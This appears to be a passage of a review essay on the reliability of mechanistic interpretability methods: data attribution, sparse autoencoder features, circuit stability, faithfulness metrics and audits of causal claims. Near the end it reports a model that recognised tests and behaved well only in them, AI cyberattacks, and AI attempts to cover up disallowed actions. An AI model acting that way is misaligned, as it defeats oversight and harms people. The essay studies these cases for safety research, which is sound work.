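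Chen, Luo and Pan also found that their changes to the data affected the models' general ability to use earlier text, and they present this as direct causal evidence that induction heads underlie that ability. That goes too far, since repetitive data might also improve the ability in ways that don't involve induction heads. A better test would vary the data while using Singh and colleagues' method of holding the heads' activations fixed during training.

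*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) applies the same approach to refusals. It fits a simple linear model that predicts from sparse autoencoder features whether Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct will refuse, then estimates how each of 200 fine-tuning examples shifts that linear model. Its scores depend on the accuracy of the autoencoder, the linear model and the influence estimate, so confirming them by retraining is even more important.

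### When attribution fails the test

In *MathaMAGICal* (November 2026), Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues examined how far attribution can be trusted while a model is learning a skill. They trained models of 86 and 152 million parameters from scratch on an equal mix of web text and artificial arithmetic. The arithmetic included multiplication followed by addition, but they kept addition followed by multiplication for the test. The larger model learned to solve all 200 test problems.

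Over a full training run of the smaller model, 44.7% of MAGIC's scores overflowed. Limiting the size of the gradients fixed the overflow, but the scores' agreement with retraining was then only 0.17 and 0.22 in two runs, close to chance. Over windows of 100 steps in the larger model, agreement was between 0.86 and 0.99.

Even accurate scores for individual blocks of text were specific to one training run. When the seed, batch size or optimiser changed, the rankings of the same blocks had a correlation of at most 0.09 between runs. The pattern by kind of data was more consistent across runs, with worked examples and single-step facts over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks.

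Lee and colleagues then removed whole kinds of data. They started from a checkpoint of the larger model that solved 17 of the 200 problems, and continued training with three seeds per arm:

| Data removed | Problems solved out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Single-step facts | 126 |
| Code | 139 |
| Descriptions in words | 144 |

The average score for worked examples was close to zero, so the sum of the block scores would not have shown how damaging it would be to remove all the worked examples. The share of extreme scores did rank the four kinds of arithmetic correctly, but a random ranking of four items would be correct one time in 24.

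The zero is hard to interpret because the worked examples had the same format as the test. Without them, the models may have learned to combine the two operations but not to write out an answer. Models trained without web text solved 15 more problems than those in the random arm, but removing that text also raised the share of arithmetic in the training data from 50% to 57%. Running more seeds would not remove either confounder.

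### What can stand in for retraining a large model?

Nobody can train a frontier model 40 times to compare two datasets. Even with models of up to 160 million parameters, Chen, Luo and Pan's experiments in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* took about 800 GPU-hours. They also used 384 GPU-hours to calculate influence scores for a 7-billion-parameter model, but retraining it would have taken too much compute, so they could only check whether the highest-scoring samples looked plausible.

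Small models are the most obvious substitute for large ones. Chen, Luo and Pan wrote artificial training samples that imitated the most influential ones for their 14-million-parameter model, and added them to the training data of their 160-million-parameter model. These samples raised the larger model's induction score at the end of the test period from 0.508 to 0.558, while samples derived from the larger model itself raised it only to 0.521. So for a simple mechanism that most transformers learn, a small model can be a good guide to which data helps.

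A small model may be a poor guide to how much data a larger one needs. To approximate retraining with less compute, Zhao and colleagues took pretrained Qwen2.5 models, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, and trained them further on mixtures of news and multiple-choice questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. When 10% of the data was multiple-choice, the models with 0.5 billion parameters split into two groups, one of which couldn't even answer in the right format. With the same mixture, all the models with 1.5 billion parameters scored near or above chance. Testing only the smaller size would therefore have overstated how much the seed matters in the larger one.

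Starting from a checkpoint avoids repeating the earlier training and makes it possible to compare many seeds at the point where an ability emerges. However, it cannot reveal causes that acted before the checkpoint. In the BERT experiments, once a model had gone without grammatical attention for long enough, lifting the penalty did not restore the usual development. A researcher who started from a later checkpoint would therefore have found that the penalty no longer made much difference.

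Fine-tuning takes even less compute, and it may be the right stage to study for behaviour it creates, such as refusals. Juneja and colleagues' classifiers show that seeds can matter even when every run starts from the same pretrained model, so each arm of an experiment still needs several runs. The results also depend on that starting model. Lee and colleagues gave two of their smaller models the same 800 steps of arithmetic training. The model first trained on code then solved 130 of the 200 test problems, while the one first trained on web text solved 26. Repeating only the arithmetic stage could show which arithmetic data mattered, but not the effect of the earlier training.

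## Are mechanistic findings reproducible?

Other researchers can check a reported mechanism in four ways. They can rerun the same analysis, repeat it on new prompts, repeat it on a network trained from another seed, or see whether a different method or team reaches the same conclusion. Different claims need different checks:

| Claim | Checks it needs |
|---|---|
| "This method returns circuit C for this network and these prompts" | Rerunning the analysis |
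| "This network does the task with circuit C" | New prompts and another method or team, as well as a rerun |
| "Networks trained this way learn circuit C" | New seeds, on top of all the others |

A claim that is true of one network can be false of another trained from a different seed. If one of Juneja and colleagues' text classifiers relies on shared words, it does so even if most other seeds produce better classifiers. Someone auditing a single deployed model can therefore ignore other seeds, but someone claiming that a kind of training produces a mechanism should report how often it does so across seeds. For example, Yip and colleagues found matching input and output frequencies in every neuron of 100 out of 151 modular addition networks. If those seeds are treated as a random sample, the rate for that set-up is probably between 59% and 74%.

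### Do sparse autoencoders find the same features twice?

Sparse autoencoders also start from random weights, so two trained on the same network can differ. Comparing them tests the method rather than the network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on one MLP of Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order but different seeds. They paired the latents of one with those of the other to maximize the average similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

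Two training runs of an autoencoder on the same Pythia model shared only 42% of their latents. For a larger autoencoder trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. The latent paired with it in the other run responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. A feature that fails to recur is therefore not necessarily noise, but one run can't be relied on to find all of a network's concepts.

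Other autoencoders have been much more consistent. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that 94% of latents had a match in another autoencoder of the same size trained on GPT-2 small. They compared only decoder weights and used the older ReLU design, which Paulo and Belrose found more stable than the newer TopK design. Paulo and Belrose also saw more overlap in smaller autoencoders and after longer training. So the share of features that recur depends heavily on the autoencoder and the definition of a match.

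Leask and colleagues also compared autoencoders of different sizes and found that 657 (43%) of the 1,536 latents in one had no match in another with 768 latents. Lin and Liu cite this work as showing that about a third of the larger autoencoder's features are missing from the smaller one, and treat it as evidence against the idea that autoencoders recover a network's true features. The count alone is weak evidence, because 768 latents can't match 1,536 one to one. Some of the larger autoencoder's latents would have to go unmatched or share a match even if both autoencoders worked perfectly. Adding the unmatched latents to the smaller autoencoder cut its reconstruction error by almost 10%, which suggests that it had too few latents to include them.

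A second experiment is a bigger problem for the idea that an autoencoder of the right size would give a natural list of basic units. Leask and colleagues trained another autoencoder on the decoder directions of a large one and found that many latents split into combinations of others. A latent for Albert Einstein split into parts that included science, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. A larger autoencoder therefore adds missing features but also merges simpler ones, so no size gives such a list.

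The largest study of random seeds is more encouraging. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature from one run had a match, judged by decoder weights, in about 75% of the other runs. Most features recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing the unstable features harmed reconstruction and the model's predictions far less than removing the stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation and word fragments.

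Gerasimov and colleagues argue that different runs often divide the same region of activation space in different ways. For example, suppose one run finds features along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another finds (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but no feature in one has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any feature in the other. A threshold of 0.7 would count none of them as shared.

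A classifier trained to identify one run's unstable features from their directions did about as well on another run, which supports this account. However, a run's unstable features cover roughly 60% of the available dimensions, so the regions from two runs would overlap considerably by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from several runs and built new autoencoders from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, these autoencoders reconstructed activations nearly as well as ordinary ones. Researchers who can train several autoencoders can therefore keep the features that recur, or at least report how often each feature does.

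### How stable are circuits?

Wang and colleagues worked out their name-completion circuit largely by hand. Newer methods automate the search. They estimate how much patching each connection in the network would change the output, average the estimates over many prompts, and keep the connections with the largest averages.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much the result depends on the prompts. They drew 100 new datasets by sampling the original prompts with replacement, ran the search on each, and compared the circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.56 across three models and three tasks. Two circuits with 25 connections each would get about this score if they shared 18.

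The average rose to 0.79 with freshly generated prompts and 0.80 with paraphrases. These figures aren't directly comparable with each other or with the resampling average, because the paraphrase average excludes the subject-verb agreement task, and a dataset resampled with replacement contains only about 63% of the original prompts, some of them several times. It would be surprising if rewording prompts really disturbed circuits less than resampling them.

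The settings of the search mattered even more. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, Méloux and colleagues compared the circuits from seven settings with a median circuit. One task was to complete a date range with a later year, as in "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19". The least typical circuit for this task had an overlap of 0.09 with the median. The lowest overlap on the name-completion task was 0.07, but the circuits for that task had at most 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Circuits that don't reproduce a behaviour aren't evidence of whether a good circuit for it would be stable. The date circuits are better evidence because most disagreed with the model on only about 20% of prompts.

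Some of the instability comes from approximating patching effects rather than calculating them exactly. When Méloux and colleagues calculated the effects exactly in GPT-2 small, a connection's effect typically varied between prompts by about half its average. With the approximation, the variation was often larger than the average.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose a better shortcut. The usual method moves the input gradually from the altered prompt to the original, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies that average by the activation's total change. The new method multiplies the gradient at each step by the activation's change at that step, then adds the results. Suppose an activation stays at 0 for the first half of the move, where the gradient is 5, then rises to 2 in the second half, where the gradient is 1. The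 usual method multiplies the total change of 2 by the average gradient of 3 and gives 6. The new one gives 0 × 5 + 2 × 1 = 2, which is what the activation contributed. In tests on four models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, circuits found from different samples of prompts overlapped at least as much with the new method as with the usual one, and often more.

A better estimate doesn't remove the differences between phrasings. Wu, Tonin and Cevher identified a circuit separately for each of 1,000 verb-agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, and the circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. Méloux and colleagues' paraphrase average left out this task, which may partly explain why the two studies seem to disagree. However, Wu, Tonin and Cevher found that circuits also depended on the template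 in the other two tasks. They suggest that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in any number of ways.

Circuits with different connections can be interchangeable, as some in Pythia models are, so low overlap between circuits doesn't prove that a network uses several algorithms. Using one prompt's circuit on another prompt is a more direct test than counting shared connections. Wu, Tonin and Cevher describe a circuit that failed this test. It encouraged plural verbs on one prompt, but patching it on another made the model favour singular verbs.

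### Why does the same circuit get different scores?

Even for a fixed circuit, the faithfulness score depends on how researchers measure it. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of whole attention heads and found that their circuit preserved 87% of GPT-2 small's preference for the right name. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, scored the same circuit with other reasonable methods. When they replaced the signals along individual connections instead, the median score was well over 100%, so the circuit typically preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. Some other methods gave scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit preferred the wrong name.

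A circuit's score also depends on how results are averaged across prompts. If the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2, dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%. Averaging the percentages for each prompt gives (75% + 200%)/2, or 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and the second would have given them a substantially higher score.

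Miller and colleagues also found prompts with scores of tens of thousands of per cent, and worried that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found that the most extreme scores usually arise when the full model's output barely favours one answer, so a small discrepancy is divided by a number close to zero. Reporting the discrepancy alongside the percentage avoids this problem. The worry partly remains, because Miller and colleagues also saw scores vary widely among ordinary prompts.

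Some of the other differences arise because each type of ablation measures something different, not because of errors. Replacing activations with averages from similar sentences tests only the choice between names. Setting activations to zero also removes whatever makes the model produce a name, so a circuit then has to include the components responsible for that. Two teams can therefore get different scores for the same circuit and both be right. Miller and colleagues found that no two of seven earlier studies used the same method, which makes the published percentages hard to compare.

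### What recurs in other networks?

Researchers comparing networks trained from different random seeds have to match components by the role they play rather than by their position. Swapping two attention heads in the same layer, along with their weights, leaves a transformer's computation unchanged, so there is no reason to expect the third head in one network to match the third head in another.

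Some mechanisms recur reliably. Induction heads formed in all four sizes of Pythia model that Chen, Luo and Pan studied. Networks trained on modular addition used the same broad strategy, combining a few frequencies, across different depths and training settings. Yip and colleagues looked for a more detailed pattern and found it in only two thirds of their networks. Researchers still disagree about whether networks that share the broad strategy use the same algorithm. A finding is more likely to replicate when it is described broadly, because more networks fit a broad description.

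This evidence comes from simple mechanisms in small models. Testing whether the two addition pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku also form under a different random seed would require training the whole model again. Testing more prompts or tracing addition with another method is much more feasible, and those are the checks that matter for a claim about Claude 3.5 Haiku itself.

### Statistical tests of circuits

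A percentage such as 87% doesn't come with a standard for how high it should be. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three requirements for an ideal circuit into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to score higher than the other.
- **Independence.** With the circuit removed, the rest of the model's scores should be unrelated to the full model's scores.
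- **Minimality.** Removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing one that the researchers added at random.

The tests covered six published circuits. Two are from networks that researchers built to run a known program, and the other four are from trained transformers.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both built-in circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
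| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Choosing between two names | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Shi and colleagues say that, despite these failures, the circuits are far from random parts of the model, and that two of them could lose 20% of their connections with little effect. A circuit that scores 0.01 below the model on every prompt would fail the equivalence test, but one that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest would pass. In all three tests, a circuit passes unless the data provide enough evidence against it, so a small sample makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues also propose more flexible tests, which compare a circuit with randomly chosen circuits from the same model. These resemble comparisons with randomised networks, except that the weights stay the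 same.

### Networks with known answers and shared benchmarks

The built-in circuits come from Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer. Because researchers know the program, they can check whether a search method recovers it. In an earlier study, three automatic methods failed to fully recover two such circuits. Miller and colleagues traced the failure to the reference circuits used to grade the methods. One of the programs calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. A connection in its network carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero breaks the program, but replacing its signal with one from another input changes nothing. The reference circuit included the connection, but the search methods tested connections by replacement, so it had no effect in their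 tests. With reference circuits based on replacement and two of the methods adapted to score connections, all three recovered both circuits perfectly.

Testing a method on a compiled network, whose program is known, is a useful check, since a method that fails there is unlikely to work on an unknown program. Success is weaker evidence because compiled networks have none of the backup components and overlapping functions that make trained networks hard to analyse.

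Shared benchmarks use trained models instead. The best known, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), covers four tasks and five models and has two tracks. One track tests how well methods find the circuit for a task, using a score that combines faithfulness across circuits of many sizes. The other tests how well methods find where a model represents a variable, such as the order of two names, by changing that variable and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

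For circuits, the best methods either estimated patching effects from gradients or learned which components to switch off. For variables, distributed alignment search did best, and sparse autoencoder features were no better than neurons. Later that year, a competition based on the benchmark brought further gains. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that the most effective ways to find circuits were combining several methods and filtering out components whose effects were unstable. This fits with Méloux and colleagues' finding that noise in the estimates carries over into the circuits.

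Non-linear methods brought the biggest improvements in finding variables, but they need more caution because a flexible enough non-linear map can match an algorithm even to a network with random weights. A benchmark of trained models has no answer key, so a high score shows only that a method found something that controls the output in the expected way. The benchmark does allow fair comparisons between methods, because it fixes the prompts and the type of ablation. Miller and colleagues found such comparisons impossible with published scores.

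### Two audits of causal claims

Two audits in 2026 examined how researchers report their findings. Neither reran any experiments.

Joshi and colleagues' pilot study rated 53.5% of claims as overstated. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the main coding under human oversight. It extracted 186 claims from the 50 papers and gave each one two rungs on the causal ladder, one for what the method could establish and one for the claim's wording. The second rung came from a list of typical phrases, in which "correlates with" counted as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes" and "the circuit" as counterfactual. The papers covered the main types of method but were not a random sample.

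Seven language models, including the original one, then recoded the same claims. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between coders, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. It was 0.66 for the methods and 0.56 for the wording, and the wording score fell below the threshold of 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues set in advance. The share of claims coded as overstated ranged from 34% to 66% across models, and Claude Opus 4.5 itself gave 42% with a fixed prompt. The audit therefore supports the conclusion that strong wording is common, but not a precise estimate of how common.

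The list of phrases is also open to dispute, because it places "encodes" on the top rung while a checklist for authors in the same paper treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. A probing study that says a model "encodes" tense therefore overstates its result by two rungs according to the list, but not at all according to the checklist. Strong wording also isn't a sign that a result will fail to replicate. Joshi and colleagues mention one paper that described its work as full reverse-engineering and whose findings several groups have since replicated.

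In Lin and Liu's first audit, one coder assessed 10 hand-picked papers from four areas of interpretability. None had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, though six discussed some of them. The coder judged that eight papers used a score such as faithfulness in place of all or part of an argument that the explanation was the right one. The coder also found no paper with a test that could have falsified its claim. That seems harsh on Wang and colleagues, who searched for cases where their circuit was incomplete and reported finding some.

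The second audit covered 30 papers, but its two coders saw only the title, abstract and publication details of each. Lin and Liu's most prominent result is that none of the 30 had a dedicated section on assumptions. An abstract can't contain such a section and would rarely mention one, so this result adds almost nothing to the first audit. The coders agreed in 57% of cases on how far each paper disclosed its assumptions, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.26. Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 papers that substituted a score for an argument, depending on how they resolved the coders' disagreements.

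Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement strengthens their case because it shows that papers don't state their assumptions clearly. It could just as easily mean that the coding rules were vague or that abstracts contain too little information. But their proposal doesn't depend on the counts, because a reader can't judge a causal claim without knowing its assumptions.

### Disclosing what a claim assumes

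Lin and Liu propose that any paper making a causal claim should say so in the abstract, name the strategy that supports the claim, list the assumptions, run a test that at least one of them could fail, and explain what would change if they were false. They borrow the idea from econometrics, where authors routinely defend the assumptions that let them interpret a correlation as a causal effect. Joshi and colleagues add in their checklist that authors should state the exact quantity they measured and the models and tasks to which the result applies.

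Take the claim that GPT-2 small prefers the right name because of its name movers, the heads that copy a name from earlier in the sentence. Let D be the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. A suitable estimand is

Δ = average of [D(normal run) − D(name movers patched)],

taken over sentences from Wang and colleagues' 15 templates. The patched values come from the same sentences with three unrelated names, so they carry no information about the right answer. The strategy is intervention, which rules out confounding by earlier layers. But Δ measures what the name movers contribute to ordinary runs only under further assumptions:

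1. No other component makes up for the name movers when they are patched.
2. Later layers respond to the patched values in the usual way, and the patch doesn't open a route that is normally dormant.
3. The 15 templates are representative of the sentences that the claim is about.

A researcher can test the first assumption by recording how much every other head adds to D before and after the patch. If the assumption is true, those amounts should stay roughly the same. In GPT-2 small, they change because backup heads take over. The researcher can therefore no longer say that the model needs its name movers, and Δ greatly understates what they do in an ordinary run. The researcher can still make the narrower claim that the name movers supply the name when the network is intact. To support it, the researcher would measure their direct effect on the logits while holding the other heads at their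 original values.

The third assumption also needs a test that could fail. The researcher could write 20 new templates and decide in advance that the claim fails on any template where the name movers' direct effect is less than half its original average. If it fails on six, the claim covers only the kinds of sentence in the other 14, and the six need a separate explanation. Such failures could easily happen, given how much circuits varied between templates in Wu, Tonin and Cevher's experiments.

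Lin and Liu accept that a required section could turn into boilerplate, since a list of assumptions is easy to write and authors could copy it from one paper to the next. A threshold set in advance is harder to fake, and so is a result that forced the authors to narrow their claim.

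## Is causal evidence necessary?

Checking assumptions and searching for rival explanations takes a lot of work, and some researchers doubt that every claim about a network's algorithm needs it. Someone who only wants to predict how a model will behave on new inputs may be able to do so without knowing what causes the behaviour. The best evidence for this view is *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025; since revised), which grew out of a workshop paper, *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024).

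Li and colleagues point out that geneticists learn a good deal from correlations, such as the one between red hair and tolerance of painkillers, and that interventions can mislead biologists too. Editing genes with CRISPR can activate p53, a protein that suppresses tumours, so experimenters may inadvertently select cells with a defective p53 response, which distorts cancer research.

### Parentheses that fit two rules

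Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses. A model could classify all the training strings correctly with either of two rules. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many closing parentheses as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from left to right, the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones. Half the training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither. The researchers then tested the models on 1,000 new strings for which the two rules give different answers, such as )()(, which has equal counts but starts with a closing parenthesis.

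The models had one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three levels of weight decay. For each combination, Li and colleagues trained 15 models that differed in their starting weights or data order. Every model classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly, but their results on the new ones varied. Sixty-six accepted all the new strings, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them, which is close to what the nesting rule requires. Another 18 accepted all the new strings that began with an opening parenthesis and no others. They can't have relied on this shortcut for familiar strings, because it gets half of the unacceptable ones wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that it was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings.

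Li and colleagues predicted which rule a model would follow by examining its attention on familiar strings at the final token, where it classifies the string. They call a position a violation if the closing parentheses up to that point outnumber the opening ones, as they do after the first and third symbols of )()(. A "hierarchical head" gives every violation more attention than every other position, or the reverse, on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both. They predicted that a model with at least one hierarchical head would follow the nesting rule.

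Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the new strings. About a third of the models that rejected most of the new strings had no such head. Li and colleagues also compared three predictors on held-out models. Each score below is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind, so 0.5 is chance.

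| Predictor | Models held out at random | All models with one depth and weight decay held out |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When models were held out at random, how a model was trained predicted which rule it had learned better than its internals did. The 0.54 in the last column was almost inevitable, since the held-out models all shared the same depth and weight decay, and the number of heads made no significant difference. The column does show that attention patterns carry some information about which rule a model learned, even among models trained with the same settings. But the general statistics, such as the largest attention weight, did slightly better than hierarchical heads without using the idea of a violation, so the prediction didn't depend on the part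 that a person would find explanatory.

### A pattern that predicts a rule and suppresses it

Hierarchical heads come in two main kinds. Violation-detecting heads attend more to violations. Sign-matching heads do so only if the last symbol is a violation, and otherwise attend more to the other positions. Each new string has equal counts of opening and closing brackets by the end, so its last symbol is never a violation. On )()(, a violation-detecting head therefore attends more to the first and third symbols, and a sign-matching head to the second and fourth.

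Both kinds of head correlated about equally well with the nesting rule. Li and colleagues then forced every head to spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens. Models with violation-detecting heads became worse at rejecting the new strings, as one would expect if those heads helped to apply the rule, but models with sign-matching heads became better. Ablating one head at a time, or substituting a head's average attention pattern, had the same effects. A sign-matching head is evidence that a model follows the nesting rule, even though the head interferes with the rule. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads are either side effects of learning to nest or parts that malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

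Li and colleagues found the suppression when they classified heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When they classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, in the paper's appendix, ablation tended to make both groups of models worse at applying the nesting rule. One reason may be that a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on new ones. The prediction that matters in practice uses familiar strings, because anyone who has already run the model on the new strings can read its answers. So a pattern can predict a rule and suppress it, but the evidence that the pattern measured on familiar strings does so is weaker than the headline result suggests.

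The ablations also affected familiar and new strings very differently. Flattening all the attention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but substantially changed accuracy on new ones. The correlation between the two effects across models was 0.24. A weak correlation is not surprising when one effect is nearly always close to zero, but a researcher with only familiar data would still have concluded that attention patterns barely mattered. Li and colleagues suggest that redundant circuits compensate on familiar strings and become unreliable on others.

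Li and colleagues' second task was turning statements into questions, as in the work of Qin and colleagues. They analysed 79 models that all answered familiar questions perfectly and differed essentially only in their random seeds. They checked whether each model had an attention head in its first three layers that, just before the question begins, gives more than 20% of its attention to the main clause's auxiliary verb. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76% favoured the hierarchical rule on new sentences. The reported figures imply that about 40% of the other 20 models did too, so the head is some evidence that a model favours the hierarchical rule, but it is far from conclusive.

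Ablating these heads changed accuracy on new sentences by less than one percentage point. The evidence also doesn't fully support the heads' name, "Main Auxiliary-Detecting". In every familiar sentence the main auxiliary is also the first one, so a head that detects the first auxiliary would produce the same pattern. The correlation with the hierarchical rule holds under either description.

Li and colleagues describe the reversal they found in their experiments with parentheses as proof that such cases exist, not as a general result. They knew the candidate rules in advance and could train hundreds of models. In larger models, individual heads matter less, random variation has a smaller effect, and interpretable patterns are harder to find.

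### Predicting when one model will fail

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tried to predict whether a language model would answer a particular prompt correctly. Their five tasks included the sentences about Mary and John, multiple-choice exam questions, and questions about whether an item's price lies between two bounds. They created unfamiliar prompts by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as replacing the dollar sign with the lira sign, or by using different inputs, such as names from another language. The models were less accurate on these prompts.

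Their strongest method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows when a single variable determines the answer:

1. On familiar prompts that the model gets right, use distributed alignment search to find the directions that carry a variable from a known algorithm for the task.
2. Run the model on a new prompt, and save its answer and the value of the variable.
3. Insert that value into runs on several familiar prompts.
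4. Average the probability that these runs give to the answer from step 2.

Suppose the model answers "yes" to a question about a price in lira, and four patched runs give "yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.85. The score is 0.875, which suggests the answer came from the variable. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 0.45, and the original "yes" probably depended on something else in the prompt. Huang and colleagues treat a low score as a sign that the model has departed from its usual solution and is more likely to be wrong.

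Counterfactual simulation was compared with the model's own confidence and with probes trained on activations chosen without causal tests. It raised the average score, which measures how well a method ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, by 13.84% over earlier methods. A second method, value probing, judges an answer by how close the variable's value is to the boundary between two possible values. It also beat the non-causal probes on unfamiliar prompts.

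Counterfactual simulation uses several extra runs per prompt, so some of its advantage might come from averaging rather than from knowing the mechanism. It can also miss errors in which the model misreads the price and then reasons correctly from the wrong value, because the patched runs will confirm the wrong answer. Value probing is closer to a direct comparison between causal and non-causal features because it reads only one set of activations. Both methods need an algorithm that researchers have already identified and located in the network, although a partial account was enough for some of the tasks.

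### Do the two results conflict?

Li and colleagues predict which of many models will follow a rule, while Huang and colleagues predict which of many prompts one model will get right. A marker that works for one purpose can be useless for the other. For example, the presence of a hierarchical head can't help predict which prompts a model will get right, because a model that has the head has it on every prompt.

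The difference also explains why a part that does nothing useful can still be a good predictor. Across a population of models, whatever in training produced the nesting rule may also have produced the sign-matching heads. This common cause would undermine a claim that the heads implement the rule, but it is also why they can predict whether a model has the rule. Within a single trained model the weights are fixed, so any correlation between an activation and correct answers must come from the prompts and may vanish when they change. A variable that later layers use is more likely to stay informative, because those layers have not changed.

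An explanation backed by causal evidence is more likely to hold on new inputs, but it may not. The sign-matching heads that changed their behaviour on new strings are evidence that a component's role can shift with the input. Huang and colleagues partly avoid this problem by checking whether the model's answer still depends on the variable for each new prompt. Neither study tested the other's claim. Li and colleagues did not test whether causally important heads would have predicted the rule better across models, and Huang and colleagues did not compare models by which components they contained.

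Li and colleagues' method is hard to use on a frontier model because nobody has hundreds of copies trained with different seeds. A less demanding version might compare a few existing models. *Inside-Out* (2026) uses the circuits of image models to choose the best model for new, unlabelled data and then to monitor that model as its inputs change.

### The pragmatic turn

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, also led the study that discovered the Clock. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing a proxy task, which is a task with objectively measurable results where success would be evidence of progress towards a safety goal. It advises researchers to start with the simplest methods, such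 as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and to develop something more complex only if those fail.

The DeepMind team's main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising tests and deliberately behaved well in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being evaluated, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They didn't need a full account of how the model recognises a test to do this.

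The team also draws on its own disappointment with sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024 it measured progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity, and learned little about whether the autoencoders were useful. It learned more by testing specific predictions. For example, it had expected probes built on a few autoencoder latents to work better than other probes on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

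This position still leaves room for causal evidence. Steering is an intervention, and the rise from 0% to 8% is a causal effect. The team gives up the aim of finding a complete mechanism, but it doesn't rule out that others may find one with more time and investment.

Some critics think this gives up too much. One commenter on the post argued that the most important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that interpretability methods require more resources than black-box ones but have to beat them on the same metric, so work survives because it improves the metric rather than because it produces understanding. This is a real danger if researchers use only one metric, but less so if the proxy task can't be solved without the understanding they want.

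Anthropic's interpretability team has changed direction for similar reasons. Lindsey's update of 3 December 2026 explains that the team now favours work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so researchers may catch fewer problems by reading its outputs. The team therefore wants monitors that read activations directly.

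Another reason is a series of incidents, including AI cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts by AI to cover up disallowed actions. Anthropic's team now investigates the root causes of such behaviour, often by finding out what a model was "thinking" when it acted or which features of the situation caused its decision. These are causal questions about particular events. The team has become more practical and, in this part of its work, more dependent on causal evidence.

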